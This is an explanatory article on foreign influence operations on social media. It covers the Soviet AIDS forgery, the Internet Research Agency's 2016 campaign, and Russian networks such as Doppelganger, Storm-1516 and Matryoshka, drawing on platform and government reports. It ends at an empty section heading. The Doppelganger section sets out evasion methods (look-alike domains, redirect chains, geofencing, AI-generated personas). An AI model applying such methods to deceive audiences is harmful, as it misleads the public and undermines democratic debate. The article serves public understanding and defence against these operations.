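# Foreign influence operations on social media and how democracies respond

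## What is a foreign influence operation?

A foreign influence operation is an organised effort by a government, or by people acting for it, to shape opinion or behaviour in another country, often while hiding who is behind it. On social media, operators open accounts under invented names, build websites that look like local newspapers, and pay real people to post. Since 2017, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has reported on the networks it removes. By August 2026, according to its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), it had disrupted networks from 81 countries that had targeted at least 135 countries. Of these networks, 53 came from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China. The United States was the most frequent target, followed by Ukraine and France. These figures cover only the networks Meta found on its own services, and Meta removes domestic networks as well as foreign ones.

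### Influence, interference and open persuasion

Definitions of an influence operation differ on how much secrecy matters. The Atlantic Council (2021), a Washington think tank, counts any activity that a state coordinates or supports to influence an audience in that state's interests. Read literally, this includes an ambassador's newspaper column. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines only covert operations, as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or political outcomes while concealing the identity or intentions of the people responsible. This narrower definition excludes most of the ordinary ways states try to influence opinion. Diplomats argue under their own names, and many countries legally require lobbyists to declare their clients. A state broadcaster such as Russia's RT may be slanted or wrong, but viewers can find out who pays for it.

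Open and hidden channels work together. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the European Union's diplomatic service, examined about 3,000 of the channels that appeared most often in the incidents it recorded in 2025. EEAS (2026) classed 9.5% of them as overt, meaning official accounts and state-controlled outlets, and 90.5% as covert. Most of the covert channels, making up 86% of all those classified, are "state-aligned", which means they behave like parts of a state's network but the EEAS has not attributed them to any state. Content also passes from overt channels to less open ones. In 2025 Russia's foreign intelligence service issued official statements alleging European and NATO plots to destabilise Moldova, Serbia and Georgia, and less open channels then spread them.

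Attacks on voting machinery are a separate problem from influence operations. Someone who alters a voter roll or a vote count can change a result without persuading anybody, and the defences are computer security, paper records and audits. American intelligence agencies use "election interference" for attacks on registration, voting and counting, and "election influence" for the wider effort to sway an election. European officials also use "interference" for manipulation of public debate. Hacking can support an influence operation, as when hackers steal a party's emails and the operation publishes them. A foreign state can also spread a false rumour that voting machines were hacked.

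### False content and deceptive behaviour

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive. The same kind of content is called misinformation when the person spreading it doesn't intend to deceive. Influence operations use a lot of disinformation, but they don't require it.

Meta attributes one network to ANO Dialog, an organisation that the Moscow city government founded in 2019, working with a Russian public relations firm. In the United States, the network promoted authentic Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president. It also placed favourable pieces about him on news sites that publish for payment, and surveyed Americans on whether they viewed him positively. Readers could not see that the people recommending the Reuters and Politico articles worked for a Russian campaign to improve Dmitriev's standing.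 The network falsified who was making the recommendations and how many others seemed to agree, and people judge a recommendation partly by both.

Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) covers networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people about who they are. Meta's investigators judge networks by this conduct rather than by what they post, and they apply the same test to foreign and domestic networks. The company can therefore remove a network without deciding whether its claims are true. The rule does not cover a person who sincerely repeats a falsehood under their own name.

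The European Union uses the term foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), which the EEAS's *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2021) proposed in place of "disinformation". FIMI is a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of behaviour that threatens or could harm values, procedures and political processes. It must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and the actors may be states, non-state groups or their proxies. Manipulation includes fake accounts, false claims, forged letters, online harassment and the censorship of critics. Intent is hard to prove, so the EEAS infers it from the combination and repeated use of techniques. Hénin (2023), writing for the research group EU DisinfoLab, notes that FIMI and disinformation overlap heavily, but each includes cases that the other does not.

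Coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) and foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) overlap, but an activity can be one without being the other. A French consultancy that ran fake accounts in a French election for a French client would be engaged in CIB but not FIMI, because nothing about the scheme is foreign. Suppose instead that a foreign ministry, acting under its own name, worked with its state broadcaster to promote a letter it knew was forged. That may count only as FIMI, since nobody is posing as someone else. Unlike CIB, FIMI also depends on whether the activity could damage democratic values, which is more open to dispute than whether an account is fake.

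A government can run an influence operation itself or pay a commercial firm to do it. Running such operations for paying clients is called influence-for-hire. In 2026 Meta removed an influence-for-hire network that originated in Israel and probably served several clients at once. Its operators posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists to audiences in countries as far apart as Togo and Australia.

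### The Soviet AIDS story

States ran such operations before social media, but more slowly. In July 1983 the *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper that took Soviet money, printed a letter from an anonymous "well-known American scientist and anthropologist". The writer claimed that Pentagon experiments at Fort Detrick, a military research site in Maryland, had created AIDS, and that similar work in Pakistan could soon bring the disease to India. The letter drew little attention. The historian Thomas Rid, quoted in East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023), estimated that it was about 20 percent forgery and 80 percent fact.

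Two years later the KGB, the Soviet security service, tried again. The Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*, by the historians Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring, reproduces a September 1985 telegram in which the KGB told its Bulgarian counterparts that it wanted people abroad to blame AIDS on secret American weapons research. As support, the KGB cited "facts" in the Indian press, meaning the letter it had very likely planted there. A Soviet journal cited the same letter that October. Passing an invented story through a chain of outlets until its origin is hidden is now called narrative laundering.

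East Germany's Stasi joined in under the code name "Denver". In 1986 a brochure by Jakob and Lilli Segal, two scientists living in East Germany, circulated widely at a summit of non-aligned countries in Harare. Jakob Segal seems to have believed the theory, which made him more useful. The *Sunday Express*, a British tabloid, ran a story based on his claims that October, and in March 1987 the CBS Evening News reported the Soviet allegation without including an American response. Moscow backed away from the allegation in October 1987, after the US Secretary of State confronted Mikhail Gorbachev about it. In 1992 Russian intelligence acknowledged the KGB's role.

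In an interview in The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver”*, Selvage says that some gay Americans were already accusing their government of making the AIDS virus in 1983, and that the KGB added the claim that it was made at Fort Detrick and spread the story around the world. American conspiracy theorists then cited texts that the KGB had promoted. The story continued to circulate long after the Soviet Union collapsed. South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki came to believe several such theories, including the Fort Detrick one, and by one estimate his government's delay in providing effective drugs contributed to as many as 300,000 additional deaths. Nobody can say how much responsibility the KGB bears for that, since Mbeki had other sources and other reasons.

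### Why discord can be enough

A Stasi planning paper from September 1986 lists "to spark domestic political controversies in the USA" as one aim of the AIDS campaign. Motives are rarely documented this well. Analysts mostly infer the motives of current campaigns from what the accounts post, and on that basis the EEAS describes Russia's main approach as creating new divisions or deepening existing ones.

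It is difficult to persuade a German voter to accept Moscow's account of the war in Ukraine. It is much easier to make her angrier about the cost of living if she is already angry, and this may serve Moscow just as well if a distracted and quarrelling parliament sends less aid. Operators who want to stir up anger can contradict themselves from one week to the next. They can also support both sides of a dispute, as the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, did with fake American accounts around the 2016 election. They don't need original ideas, because they can use grievances that already exist in the target country. In 2026, OpenAI found operators of Chinese origin taking up Americans' existing worries about energy prices and data centres.

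Not every state that runs influence operations aims to sow discord, and those that do also have other aims. The activity that the EEAS attributed to China in 2025 tended to dismiss criticism of the country as biased and promote a favourable picture of it.

### How a stranger's post reaches millions

The AIDS story took three years and eight months to get from the *Patriot* to American evening television, and spreading it required a friendly newspaper, a printed brochure and the help of several intelligence services. Social media made nearly every step cheaper. Opening an account and publishing in another country both cost little or nothing. In 2026 Meta removed a network whose operators, probably freelancers working for Russian individuals, had spent about $21,400 on advertisements aimed at France and several African countries. They used patriotic but non-political advertisements to gather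 an audience, then posted political material to it. About 184,200 accounts followed their Facebook Pages, so the advertising cost about 12 cents per follower, not counting wages.

Advertising is optional, because of the way platforms order what people see. A newspaper's editor decides what goes on the front page. On most large platforms software decides, separately for each user, and it can choose posts from accounts that the user has never followed. It estimates how likely the user is to react to each candidate post, then ranks the candidates by a score. In simplified form:

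score = a × P(like) + b × P(reply) + c × P(share)

P is the estimated probability of each reaction, and the company sets the weights a, b and c. Real systems use many more signals and push some kinds of post down. But engagement, meaning likes, replies, shares and similar reactions, still strongly affects the ranking. Angry replies count as engagement too, so divisive posts do well.

Small differences in engagement then compound. Suppose the software shows a post to 1,000 people, 2% of them share it, and each share puts it in front of 100 more. Every round reaches twice as many people as the last, and the tenth round after the first reaches about a million. If only 0.5% share it, each round is half the size of the last, and the post reaches a total of about 2,000 people. The number of followers the author has makes little difference in either case.

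Operators therefore try to fake the early reactions. The Israeli influence-for-hire network ran clusters of automated accounts that used AI to write relevant comments under its main accounts' posts, a method its staff called "Mother-Child". It spent only about $100 on advertisements, yet about 248,000 accounts followed its Instagram profiles, though some may have been fake. Most attempts do worse. The EEAS found that much of the AI-generated material in 2025 was low quality and drew little response from real users.

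### The Breakout Scale

Most operations barely spread and a few spread very widely, so investigators need a quick way to tell them apart. They usually use the scale Ben Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings Institution, 2020). They place each operation in one of six categories using evidence that anyone can check: how many platforms the material appears on, how many communities take it up, and who repeats it outside social media. In the table below, OpenAI made the ratings for Categories One and Three. The example for Category Two is invented, and those for Four to Six apply the scale in hindsight to Soviet stories.

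| Category | How far the operation has spread | Illustration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | One community on one platform | Accounts on X, probably of Chinese origin, post cartoons about US tariffs and get almost no response (OpenAI) |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | A fake nurse's post moves from a health workers' Facebook group to parents' and church groups |
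| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Russian operators promote a sham research institute on five platforms, with a few signs of real readers (OpenAI) |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | The *Sunday Express* prints the Fort Detrick story in 1986 |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | The rapper Kanye West embraces the claim that AIDS was a bioweapon (East Carolina University) |
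| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | A Soviet tale of weaponised mosquitoes forces the head of an American-run laboratory out of Pakistan in 1982 (East Carolina University) |

Nimmo intended the scale for comparing the probable impact of operations while they are still running. It records how far an operation spreads, and its categories below Six don't show whether anyone changed their mind or behaviour. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from the French business school think tank SKEMA Publika, argues that influence can only be assessed as a change in behaviour, measured against what would probably have happened without the operation. By that standard, platform counts are at best intermediate evidence.

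The scale also fits some operations badly. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that it suits campaigns that seek to go viral, and cites a commercial operation that used fake personas to promote clients' political narratives. Anthropic, the AI company that reported the operation in April 2025, called for new ways to assess operations like it, which work by building relationships and joining communities. For example, a fake expert who spent a year winning the trust of twenty parliamentary aides in one private group would rate as only Category One.

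## How does a campaign try to sow discord?

The best-documented example is the Internet Research Agency, whose employees in St Petersburg posed as Americans online from about 2014 to 2018. In February 2018 a US grand jury charged the agency, two other companies and 13 Russians in *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*. Robert Mueller, the special counsel who brought the case, gave a fuller account in his 2019 report to the Justice Department. Later that year, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* added data from the social media companies.

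An indictment is only an accusation, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported that the people charged were unlikely to face trial because none was in custody and Russia does not extradite its citizens. But much of the indictment's detail comes from the agency's own emails, manuals and spreadsheets, which Mueller's investigators obtained.

### Staff and money

The agency employed hundreds of people and had departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation and finance, much like a marketing firm. By April 2014 it had a department focused on the American public, known as the "translator project", and by July 2016 more than 80 people worked there. Ludmila Savchuk, a former employee whose account the Senate committee cites, said each shift had a quota of five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts. English-language staff could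 earn about $1,000 a month.

The money came from Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with Russian government catering contracts. According to the indictment, his companies recorded the payments as software support and passed them through about 14 bank accounts. By September 2016 the monthly budget for the whole operation, called Project Lakhta, exceeded $1.25 million. The project targeted Russians as well as several foreign countries, so the American campaign cost only part of that. In May 2016, three days before Prigozhin turned 55, employees persuaded an unwitting American to stand outside the White House with a sign wishing their "Dear Boss" a happy 55th birthday.

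### Choosing the issues

In June 2014 two employees of Russia's Internet Research Agency spent three weeks travelling through nine American states, after lying on their visa applications about the purpose of the trip. According to Mueller's report, they had been told to bring back photographs that showed the country in a bad light, such as empty houses with broken windows. Colleagues in Russia studied American political groups online, recording each group's size, how often it posted and how much reaction it got. In 2016 a Texas activist advised an employee posing as an American to focus on "purple states", which either party might win.

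The agency chose subjects that Americans already argued about, including race, immigration, gun rights, religion and policing. A former employee told the Russian broadcaster Dozhd that managers forbade the American desk to promote Russia or Vladimir Putin, because Americans don't normally talk about either. He said the task was to set Americans against their own government.

Russia's Internet Research Agency focused on race more than any other subject. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that more than 66% of the agency's Facebook advertisements contained a race-related term, and that 96% of its YouTube content concerned racial issues or police brutality. The KGB had also exploited racial division. Before the 1984 Los Angeles Olympics, its officers sent forged Ku Klux Klan letters to the Olympic committees of African and Asian countries.

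### Inventing Americans and winning followers

At first the agency's employees invented individual people. By early 2015 they were also inventing organisations, with Facebook pages such as "Secured Borders", "Blacktivist", "LGBT United" and "Army of Jesus". On Twitter, the invented "Jenna Abrams" gained 70,000 followers, and an account posing as the Tennessee Republican Party gained more than 100,000. Employees worked shifts that matched American time zones, kept lists of American holidays and connected through servers in the United States. Some used the stolen identities of real Americans to open payment accounts. Managers checked that posts sounded American, and some tweets were convincing enough that American news outlets quoted them as the views of ordinary citizens.

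Most posts on these pages were harmless or simply popular. In late October 2016, the page "Army of Jesus" posted messages telling its roughly 216,000 followers to rise and shine and promising that Jesus would always be by their side. On 1 November it posted that Hillary Clinton approved of removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance, and the next day it returned to religious encouragement. The Senate committee calls the political message the "payload" and the other posts a way of building trust and an audience.

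That explanation fits the pattern, but it is hard to disprove from posts alone, since any harmless post can count as preparation. Testimony from former employees is better evidence. One who worked on the agency's Russian-language operation described writing ordinary posts about cakes and music, and occasionally one that called the Ukrainian government fascist.

### Posting on both sides

The agency ran pages for people who disagreed with each other. On Instagram, its account "pray4police" had about 128,000 followers, and "cop_block_us", aimed at critics of the police, had about 110,000. On Facebook, a page against illegal immigration drew nearly 12.5 million reactions, comments and shares, and "Blacktivist" drew almost 11.2 million. Clemson University researcher Darren Linvill found that the agency's Twitter activity could move from left-wing accounts to right-wing ones within an hour. He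 took this as a sign that a single organisation was moving its staff to wherever the news made them useful.

Each page mostly told its followers what they already believed and then gave them something to be angry about. Followers of one page had no reason to suspect that the people behind it also ran a page for their opponents.

### Buying advertisements

Facebook disclosed the campaign's advertisements first, in September 2017, and they got much of the early press attention. The agency bought 3,393 of them on Facebook and Instagram for about $100,000 over two years. Facebook estimated that 11.4 million Americans saw at least one, but 56% of the views came after the 2016 election, and nobody saw about a quarter of the advertisements. Only about 5% of the advertisements seen before the election named Clinton or Donald Trump.

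Many of the advertisements invited people to follow a page, whose posts could then reach them for free. The agency's targeting was fairly basic. It chose broad locations and interests and didn't use the Facebook tool that lets advertisers upload their own lists of people to reach. The Senate committee concluded that advertisements were not central to the operation, because the agency published far more material as ordinary free posts.

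### Bringing people into the street

In 2015 the agency offered free hot dogs in New York to see whether a Facebook event could draw a crowd. People came, according to the Russian news outlet RBC, and the agency began using events much more often. Typically a fake activist announced a rally, found a real American to run it and made an excuse for not attending.

Facebook identified at least 130 events promoted by 13 of the agency's pages, and about 62,500 users said they would go to one. Attendance ranged from almost nobody to several hundred. For rallies in Florida in August 2016, the agency paid one American to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to dress as Clinton in a prison uniform. It also paid an African-American activist about $700 to teach 12 self-defence classes in a park. By August 2016, its employees had a list of more than 100 Americans they had contacted, with notes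 on each person's political views and the tasks they had been given.

Agency employees also posed as activists to ask Trump campaign staff and volunteers for help with rallies, and some volunteers agreed to supply signs. Mueller found no evidence that any American knowingly coordinated with the agency.

#### The Houston rallies

The best-known case took place outside the Islamic Da'wah Center in Houston, which was opening a library. "Heart of Texas", an agency page that promoted Texan secession, advertised a protest there at noon on 21 May 2016 to "Stop Islamification of Texas". The Texas Tribune (2017) reported that a second agency page, "United Muslims of America", advertised a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time. Each page eventually had at least 250,000 followers. A "spokesperson" for Heart of Texas answered questions from the Houston Press, a local newspaper,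 before the Russian connection was known.

About 12,000 people viewed the anti-Islam event on Facebook, according to figures from the committee's chairman, Richard Burr, in Business Insider. About a dozen people turned up to protest, some with Confederate flags. The Houston Press put the number of counter-protesters at 60, while a local organiser told the television station KHOU there were about 135. The two groups shouted at each other, and nobody from Heart of Texas appeared. Burr said that promoting both events cost Russia about $200, which presumably excludes wages.

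The agency may have been responsible for only one side of this confrontation. Chris Martin, a counter-protester, told the San Antonio Current that Houston residents had organised the main counter-protest without Russian involvement. He had come in response to a local resident's invitation, which had the same name as the Russian event. The matching names suggest that one invitation borrowed from the other, so the Russian page may still have had some influence. But if Martin is right, the agency only needed to start the first protest, because residents had their own reasons to oppose it.

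### What "126 million people" means

In November 2017 Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch, told the Senate committee that about 126 million people may have been "served" content from an agency page, meaning that Facebook's software may have put at least one such post in their feed over two years. About 29 million people received posts directly from the agency's pages. The larger estimate also includes people who received them because others had shared, liked or followed them.

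Someone who scrolled past a single Bible verse from "Army of Jesus" therefore counts the same as someone who read "Secured Borders" every day. The estimate also includes posts published after the election. It doesn't show how many people read a post, believed it or changed their vote. Researchers have studied those questions separately.

The companies' figures for the three main platforms also measure different things:

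| Platform | Agency posts in the Senate data | Engagement | Company's estimate of people reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | Over 60,000 | 76.5 million | 126 million may have received a post |
| Instagram | Over 116,000 | 187 million | 20 million received content |
| Twitter | About 8.5 million | 72 million | 1.4 million may have been in contact with an account |

Instagram drew more than twice as much engagement as Facebook, though its estimated audience was much smaller. Researchers advising the committee thought that estimate was probably too low. The Twitter total includes many posts not meant for Americans, since 57% of the posts in it were in Russian.

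These numbers are large, but the total volume of political discussion was much larger. In the last month of the 2016 campaign alone, American Facebook users produced about 2 billion likes, posts, comments and shares about Trump and Clinton. The agency's Facebook pages drew less than 4% as many over their entire existence, on all subjects.

### Discord or an advantage for Trump?

The agency's documents show both aims. A strategy paper from May 2014, before the Republicans had an obvious favourite, set the goal of spreading distrust "towards the candidates and the political system in general". In February 2016 managers told staff to criticise Clinton and the other candidates at every opportunity, "except Sanders and Trump - we support them". Later that year a reviewer reprimanded the employee running "Secured Borders" for publishing too few posts against Clinton.

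Even apparent support for Clinton could be meant to hurt her. In July 2016 the agency promoted a rally called "Support Hillary. Save American Muslims", and recruited someone to hold a sign with a quotation praising sharia law that was attributed to her. In the autumn its accounts urged Black and Muslim Americans to stay at home or vote for a third party. Young Mie Kim, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, found no comparable effort to discourage voters on the right.

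Only about 6% of the agency's tweets, 7% of its Facebook posts and 18% of its Instagram posts mentioned Trump or Clinton by name. Its activity increased after the election, by 59% on Facebook and 238% on Instagram, and it began stirring up anger against Trump on the left. On 12 November 2016 it staged one rally in New York to support the president-elect and another to protest against him.

Investigators interpreted this evidence slightly differently. Mueller described a general effort to undermine the electoral system that had become a targeted operation to help Trump by early 2016. The Senate committee also found that the agency, at the Kremlin's direction, had tried to help Trump and harm Clinton, but it treated the election as part of a larger campaign to divide Americans. Burr, a Republican, and the committee's Democratic vice-chairman, Mark Warner, presented the findings together in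 *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia’s Use of Social Media* (2019).

The internal instructions are strong evidence that the campaign deliberately tried to help Trump. Only a small share of posts were about candidates, but this does little to weaken that evidence, because harmless posts helped build the audience for political ones. The activity after the election shows that sowing discord was a separate aim. The evidence that the Kremlin directed the campaign is harder for outsiders to assess, because many passages in the published Senate volume are blacked out.

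### The stolen emails were a separate operation

Russian military intelligence, the GRU, also intervened in the 2016 election, but by hacking. Starting in March 2016, its officers broke into the email accounts of people working for Clinton's campaign, including its chairman, John Podesta. In April they broke into the networks of two Democratic Party committees. They stole hundreds of thousands of documents in all.

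The GRU began publishing the material in June through a website called DCLeaks and an invented hacker, "Guccifer 2.0", who claimed to be a lone Romanian. WikiLeaks released thousands of the party's documents in July. It began publishing Podesta's emails on 7 October, less than an hour after the media released a recording of Trump speaking about women in graphic terms. In July 2018, Mueller charged 12 GRU officers over the hacking.

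The agency's employees posted as fictional Americans, whereas the GRU stole private documents and released them under false identities. The GRU also offered material directly to reporters, so its operation relied more on the documents' news value than on building a following.

The one possible sign of coordination is that the agency's Twitter accounts posted nearly 18,000 messages on 6 October, the day before the first Podesta emails appeared. Its left-wing accounts were unusually active. The Clemson researchers suspected that the agency was rousing Bernie Sanders's supporters in time for the release, but the Senate committee reported that nobody had established a clear connection.

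## How have Russia's campaigns changed since 2018?

Russia used to depend on one company, the Internet Research Agency, which had its own staff of posters. The agency closed in 2023, the year its backer, Yevgeny Prigozhin, led a brief mutiny and died in a plane crash. Contractors, freelancers and a state-linked organisation in Moscow now run separate campaigns, sometimes against the same country in the same month. They copy the websites of real newspapers, stage videos with actors, send false stories to journalists and pay real influencers. Few of them spend years building a following for a fake American persona.

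Russia's campaigns changed gradually. Just before the 2022 midterm elections, Graphika, a company that analyses online communities, found Russia-linked accounts posting racist and inflammatory material about close races for Senate and governor, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation campaigns again targeting midterms* (2022). The agency had worked in much the same way in 2016. By August 2024, though, Meta was describing four separate Russia-based networks in a single quarterly report, in addition to the long-running Doppelganger campaign.

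### Contractors, freelancers and former trolls

The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a Russian IT and public relations company. Meta named it in 2022 as an organisation behind Doppelganger, and internal SDA files that journalists obtained in 2024 added to the evidence. The US Justice Department has tied Doppelganger's early web infrastructure to SDA, to a second company, Structura National Technology, and to ANO Dialog, the organisation that tried to improve Kirill Dmitriev's standing with Americans.

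ANO Dialog is closer to the state than SDA, since the Moscow city government founded it. Meta reports that ANO Dialog is now more active in campaigns abroad. The two organizations' work overlaps. Meta found that Doppelganger and a recent ANO Dialog network had outsourced work to the same contractor and sent readers through similar chains of redirecting links, so not every named campaign is the work of a single team.

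Freelancers do some of the work from outside Russia. Those who bought the advertisements aimed at France and several African countries operated from France and Spain. Some of their fake profiles seem to have come from account farms, which create accounts in bulk and sell them. The freelancers also ran some of the same advertising material at the same time as other known Russian operations.

Some of the Internet Research Agency's former staff may still be running influence operations too. In 2026 Meta removed a network run by Russians, some of whom it had previously suspected of ties to the agency. They ran Telegram channels that impersonated Ukrainian politicians, posed as news agencies in Libya and supported the government of the Central African Republic. They also made videos intended to influence court proceedings over an Interpol extradition request involving Azerbaijan and the United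 Arab Emirates. The videos look more like work for a client than Russian foreign policy, although Meta doesn't name a client.

Outsourcing makes it easier for the Russian government to deny involvement, and when a platform removes one contractor's accounts, the others can keep operating. Outsourcing also makes motives harder to infer, because a contractor may choose a method to produce impressive numbers for a client, whether or not the method influences voters.

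### Doppelganger

Doppelganger got its name from its copies of real news sites. The method has several steps:

1. The operators register a web address that closely resembles a newspaper's, often the same name with a different ending. They copy the paper's logo and layout, then add an invented article.
2. They post a link to a disposable page instead of the copy. That page forwards the reader's browser to another page, and eventually to the false article.
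3. Their software checks where the reader is, a technique called geofencing. Someone in Germany sees the article, while a reviewer in California may see something harmless.
4. Fake accounts and advertisements spread the disposable link. When a platform blocks it, the operators replace the link and keep the copied site.

Copying the newspaper's site lets the operators use its reputation instead of earning readers' trust themselves. The redirects protect the most valuable part of the system because a platform can usually see only the first link in the chain.

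By late 2024 the operators had stopped doing most of this on Facebook and Instagram and switched to huge numbers of advertisements with a line of text over a picture and no link, which Meta calls "memes to nowhere". One carried the message that the stupidity and greed of the readers' rulers were depriving millions of people of a future. The advertisements mostly targeted Germany, France and Israel, and they built no audience because there was nothing to follow. Meta reports that its automated systems usually block them before anyone sees them. This is Meta's account of its own defences, but it is consistent with an operation that keeps replacing its accounts and never gains a following.

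It isn't clear why anyone keeps paying for this. Perhaps a few advertisements get through and the rest cost very little. SDA may also be able to present the volume of material as an achievement in itself.

### A pause, then Hungary and Armenia

Doppelganger's daily activity on Meta's services stopped suddenly in late January 2026 and did not resume for more than a month. Meta gives no reason. The campaign returned in March with the same kind of advertisement and a new target, Hungary, ahead of its election. The advertisements criticised the European Union's relations with Hungary and attacked Tisza, the opposition party led by Péter Magyar. One claimed that Magyar's people would help Tisza's inner circle get rich on EU and Hungarian taxpayers' money. In late May the operators resumed targeting France and Germany, but not Israel.

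Meta also found a smaller Russian network in Hungary, which it links to individuals in Russia without naming SDA or ANO Dialog. Its operators took more care, creating some Facebook Pages months in advance and posting legitimate news on them. Just before the campaign began, they renamed the Pages all at once to look like Hungarian and Ukrainian media. They then bought political advertisements, without declaring them as political, to promote AI-generated articles from invented news sites and investigative outlets. The articles attacked opponents of the governing party, Fidesz, and especially Tisza. Meta removed 6 Facebook accounts and 4 Pages before the vote. About 15,200 accounts followed the Pages, and the operators had spent about $1,400 on advertising.

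Péter Magyar became Hungary's prime minister after the April 2026 election. Maldita.es' *Welcome, Péter Magyar* (2026), based on monitoring by eleven fact-checking organisations, lists him among the main targets of Russian disinformation that spring. His victory doesn't show what effect the operations had, because nobody knows how his party, Tisza, would have done without them.

Before Armenia's parliamentary elections of June 2026, ANO Dialog promoted a party instead of attacking one. Its network supported "Strong Armenia" and the Russian-Armenian billionaire Samvel Karapetyan, addressing voters in Armenia and Armenians living in Germany, France and the United States. One persona, "Ani", was a probably AI-generated 25-year-old who supposedly divided her time between Berlin and Yerevan and offered "honest opinions about Armenia". The operators made AI videos of their invented people to match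 the profile photographs, created local media brands such as "Ar Media", and linked to authentic articles that suited their purpose. Meta removed 25 Facebook accounts, 13 Pages and 13 Instagram accounts. The Pages had about 9,600 followers and the Instagram accounts about 10,400.

The table compares these networks with others that Meta linked to Russia in the same report.

| People behind the network | Main targets | Assets Meta removed | Followers | Advertising |
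| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals in Russia | Hungary | 6 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages | 15,200 | $1,400 |
| ANO Dialog | Armenia and Armenians abroad | 25 Facebook accounts, 13 Pages, 13 Instagram accounts | 9,600 on Facebook, 10,400 on Instagram | Not given |
| ANO Dialog and a Russian PR firm | Moldova, the US, Ukraine, Africa | 69 Facebook accounts, 58 Pages, 3 Groups, 14 Instagram accounts | 8,000 on Facebook, 900 on Instagram | Not given |
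| SDA | The EU and Ukraine | 10 Facebook accounts, 7 Pages, 4 Instagram accounts | 1,300 on Facebook | Not given |
| Russians, some with suspected Internet Research Agency ties | Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East, Africa | 16 Facebook accounts, 24 Pages, 1 Group | 64,600 | $27,600 |
| Freelancers, probably for Russian individuals | France and African countries | 8 Facebook accounts, 24 Pages, 6 Instagram accounts | 184,200 on Facebook, 5,400 on Instagram | $21,400 |

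ANO Dialog's second network combined propaganda with opinion polling. It ran surveys with emotional, leading questions, sometimes in the name of a made-up research institute, and advertised the answers as if they were reliable statistics. SDA's small network worked more like the original Doppelganger, with redirecting links, geofencing and imitation local news brands such as "Pulse Media UA". Its subjects were the cost of living and fatigue with the war in Ukraine.

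Meta argues that constant removals force the operators to keep changing, which lowers the quality and reach of their work. The figures partly support that. The three networks tied to SDA or ANO Dialog had only about 30,000 followers between them. But the freelancers had more than six times as many on a modest budget, so operators can still gain an audience on Facebook by first posting harmless material. Meta's data also leave out X and Telegram, where some of the most visible Russian campaigns have run.

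### Storm-1516

Storm-1516 is an operation that invents scandals. Microsoft labels groups it is still trying to identify "Storm" plus a number, and other researchers have adopted the name Storm-1516. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that the operation has links to Russian military intelligence.

The operation is a modern form of the narrative laundering that the KGB practised with the *Patriot* letter. Researchers at Clemson University divide it into three stages. The operators first make up a story and place it online, perhaps in a video from a supposed whistleblower or on an imitation newspaper such as DC Weekly. They then use influencers, some of them paid, to pass it to communities likely to want to believe it. If this works, real people keep spreading the story without knowing where it came from.

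The videos often feature actors. Darren Linvill, one of the Clemson researchers, told NPR that a hallmark of Storm-1516 is to film a real person and use AI to replace the face with someone else's. This gives the operators natural speech and movement and the face they want. The influencers already have an audience that trusts them, which a new fake account lacks. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) quotes Linvill comparing the arrangement to a shoe company paying someone to praise its shoes.

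Many of the stories concern the supposed extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. In different versions he bought a villa in Egypt and a Bugatti Tourbillon sports car, while his wife spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery in New York. These details made the campaign unusually easy to measure. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the story appeared, and hardly anyone could repeat the story without using the word. Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren, whom Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, present in interview, therefore counted posts on X and calculated:

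share of conversation = posts mentioning both Zelenskyy and the keyword ÷ all posts mentioning Zelenskyy

Researchers followed 11 stories over about a year and a half. In the week after each story appeared, it accounted for an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy on X. For a story about a yacht, this share was close to zero in the weeks before it appeared.

That is a lot of attention for an invented story about a president at war, but the researchers chose well-documented stories, which had probably spread further than the ones nobody noticed. The count also includes people who didn't believe the yacht story, because posts that mocked or debunked it would contain the word "yacht" too. Linvill thinks the campaign aims to change what people discuss, and that politicians may then mistake this for what people believe. He doesn't claim that it changed minds.

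### Matryoshka and Operation Overload

Another campaign sends its false stories directly to fact-checkers. Some researchers call it Matryoshka, after the Russian nesting dolls, others call it Operation Overload, and Microsoft calls it Storm-1679.

One set of accounts posts a fabricated video or image, often with the logo of a real news organisation. A second set then replies to journalists and fact-checkers with a link to the post and asks them to verify it. The operators also email newsrooms, posing as worried members of the public.

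Investigating a fake leaves a fact-checker less time for other work. Publishing a correction tells readers about one that hardly anyone had seen, but ignoring it risks letting it spread. Newsrooms therefore check how widely a story has spread before they write about it, but this campaign tries to interfere with that check as well.

In the autumn of 2026, Matryoshka's videos on X reached as many as 200,000 views within an hour and then stopped gaining views. They got almost no likes or reposts. Bloomberg concluded, according to Meduza's summary, that the operators had inflated the view counts with fake engagement. An editor who looked only at the view count would think a video had gone viral.

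### Paying real influencers

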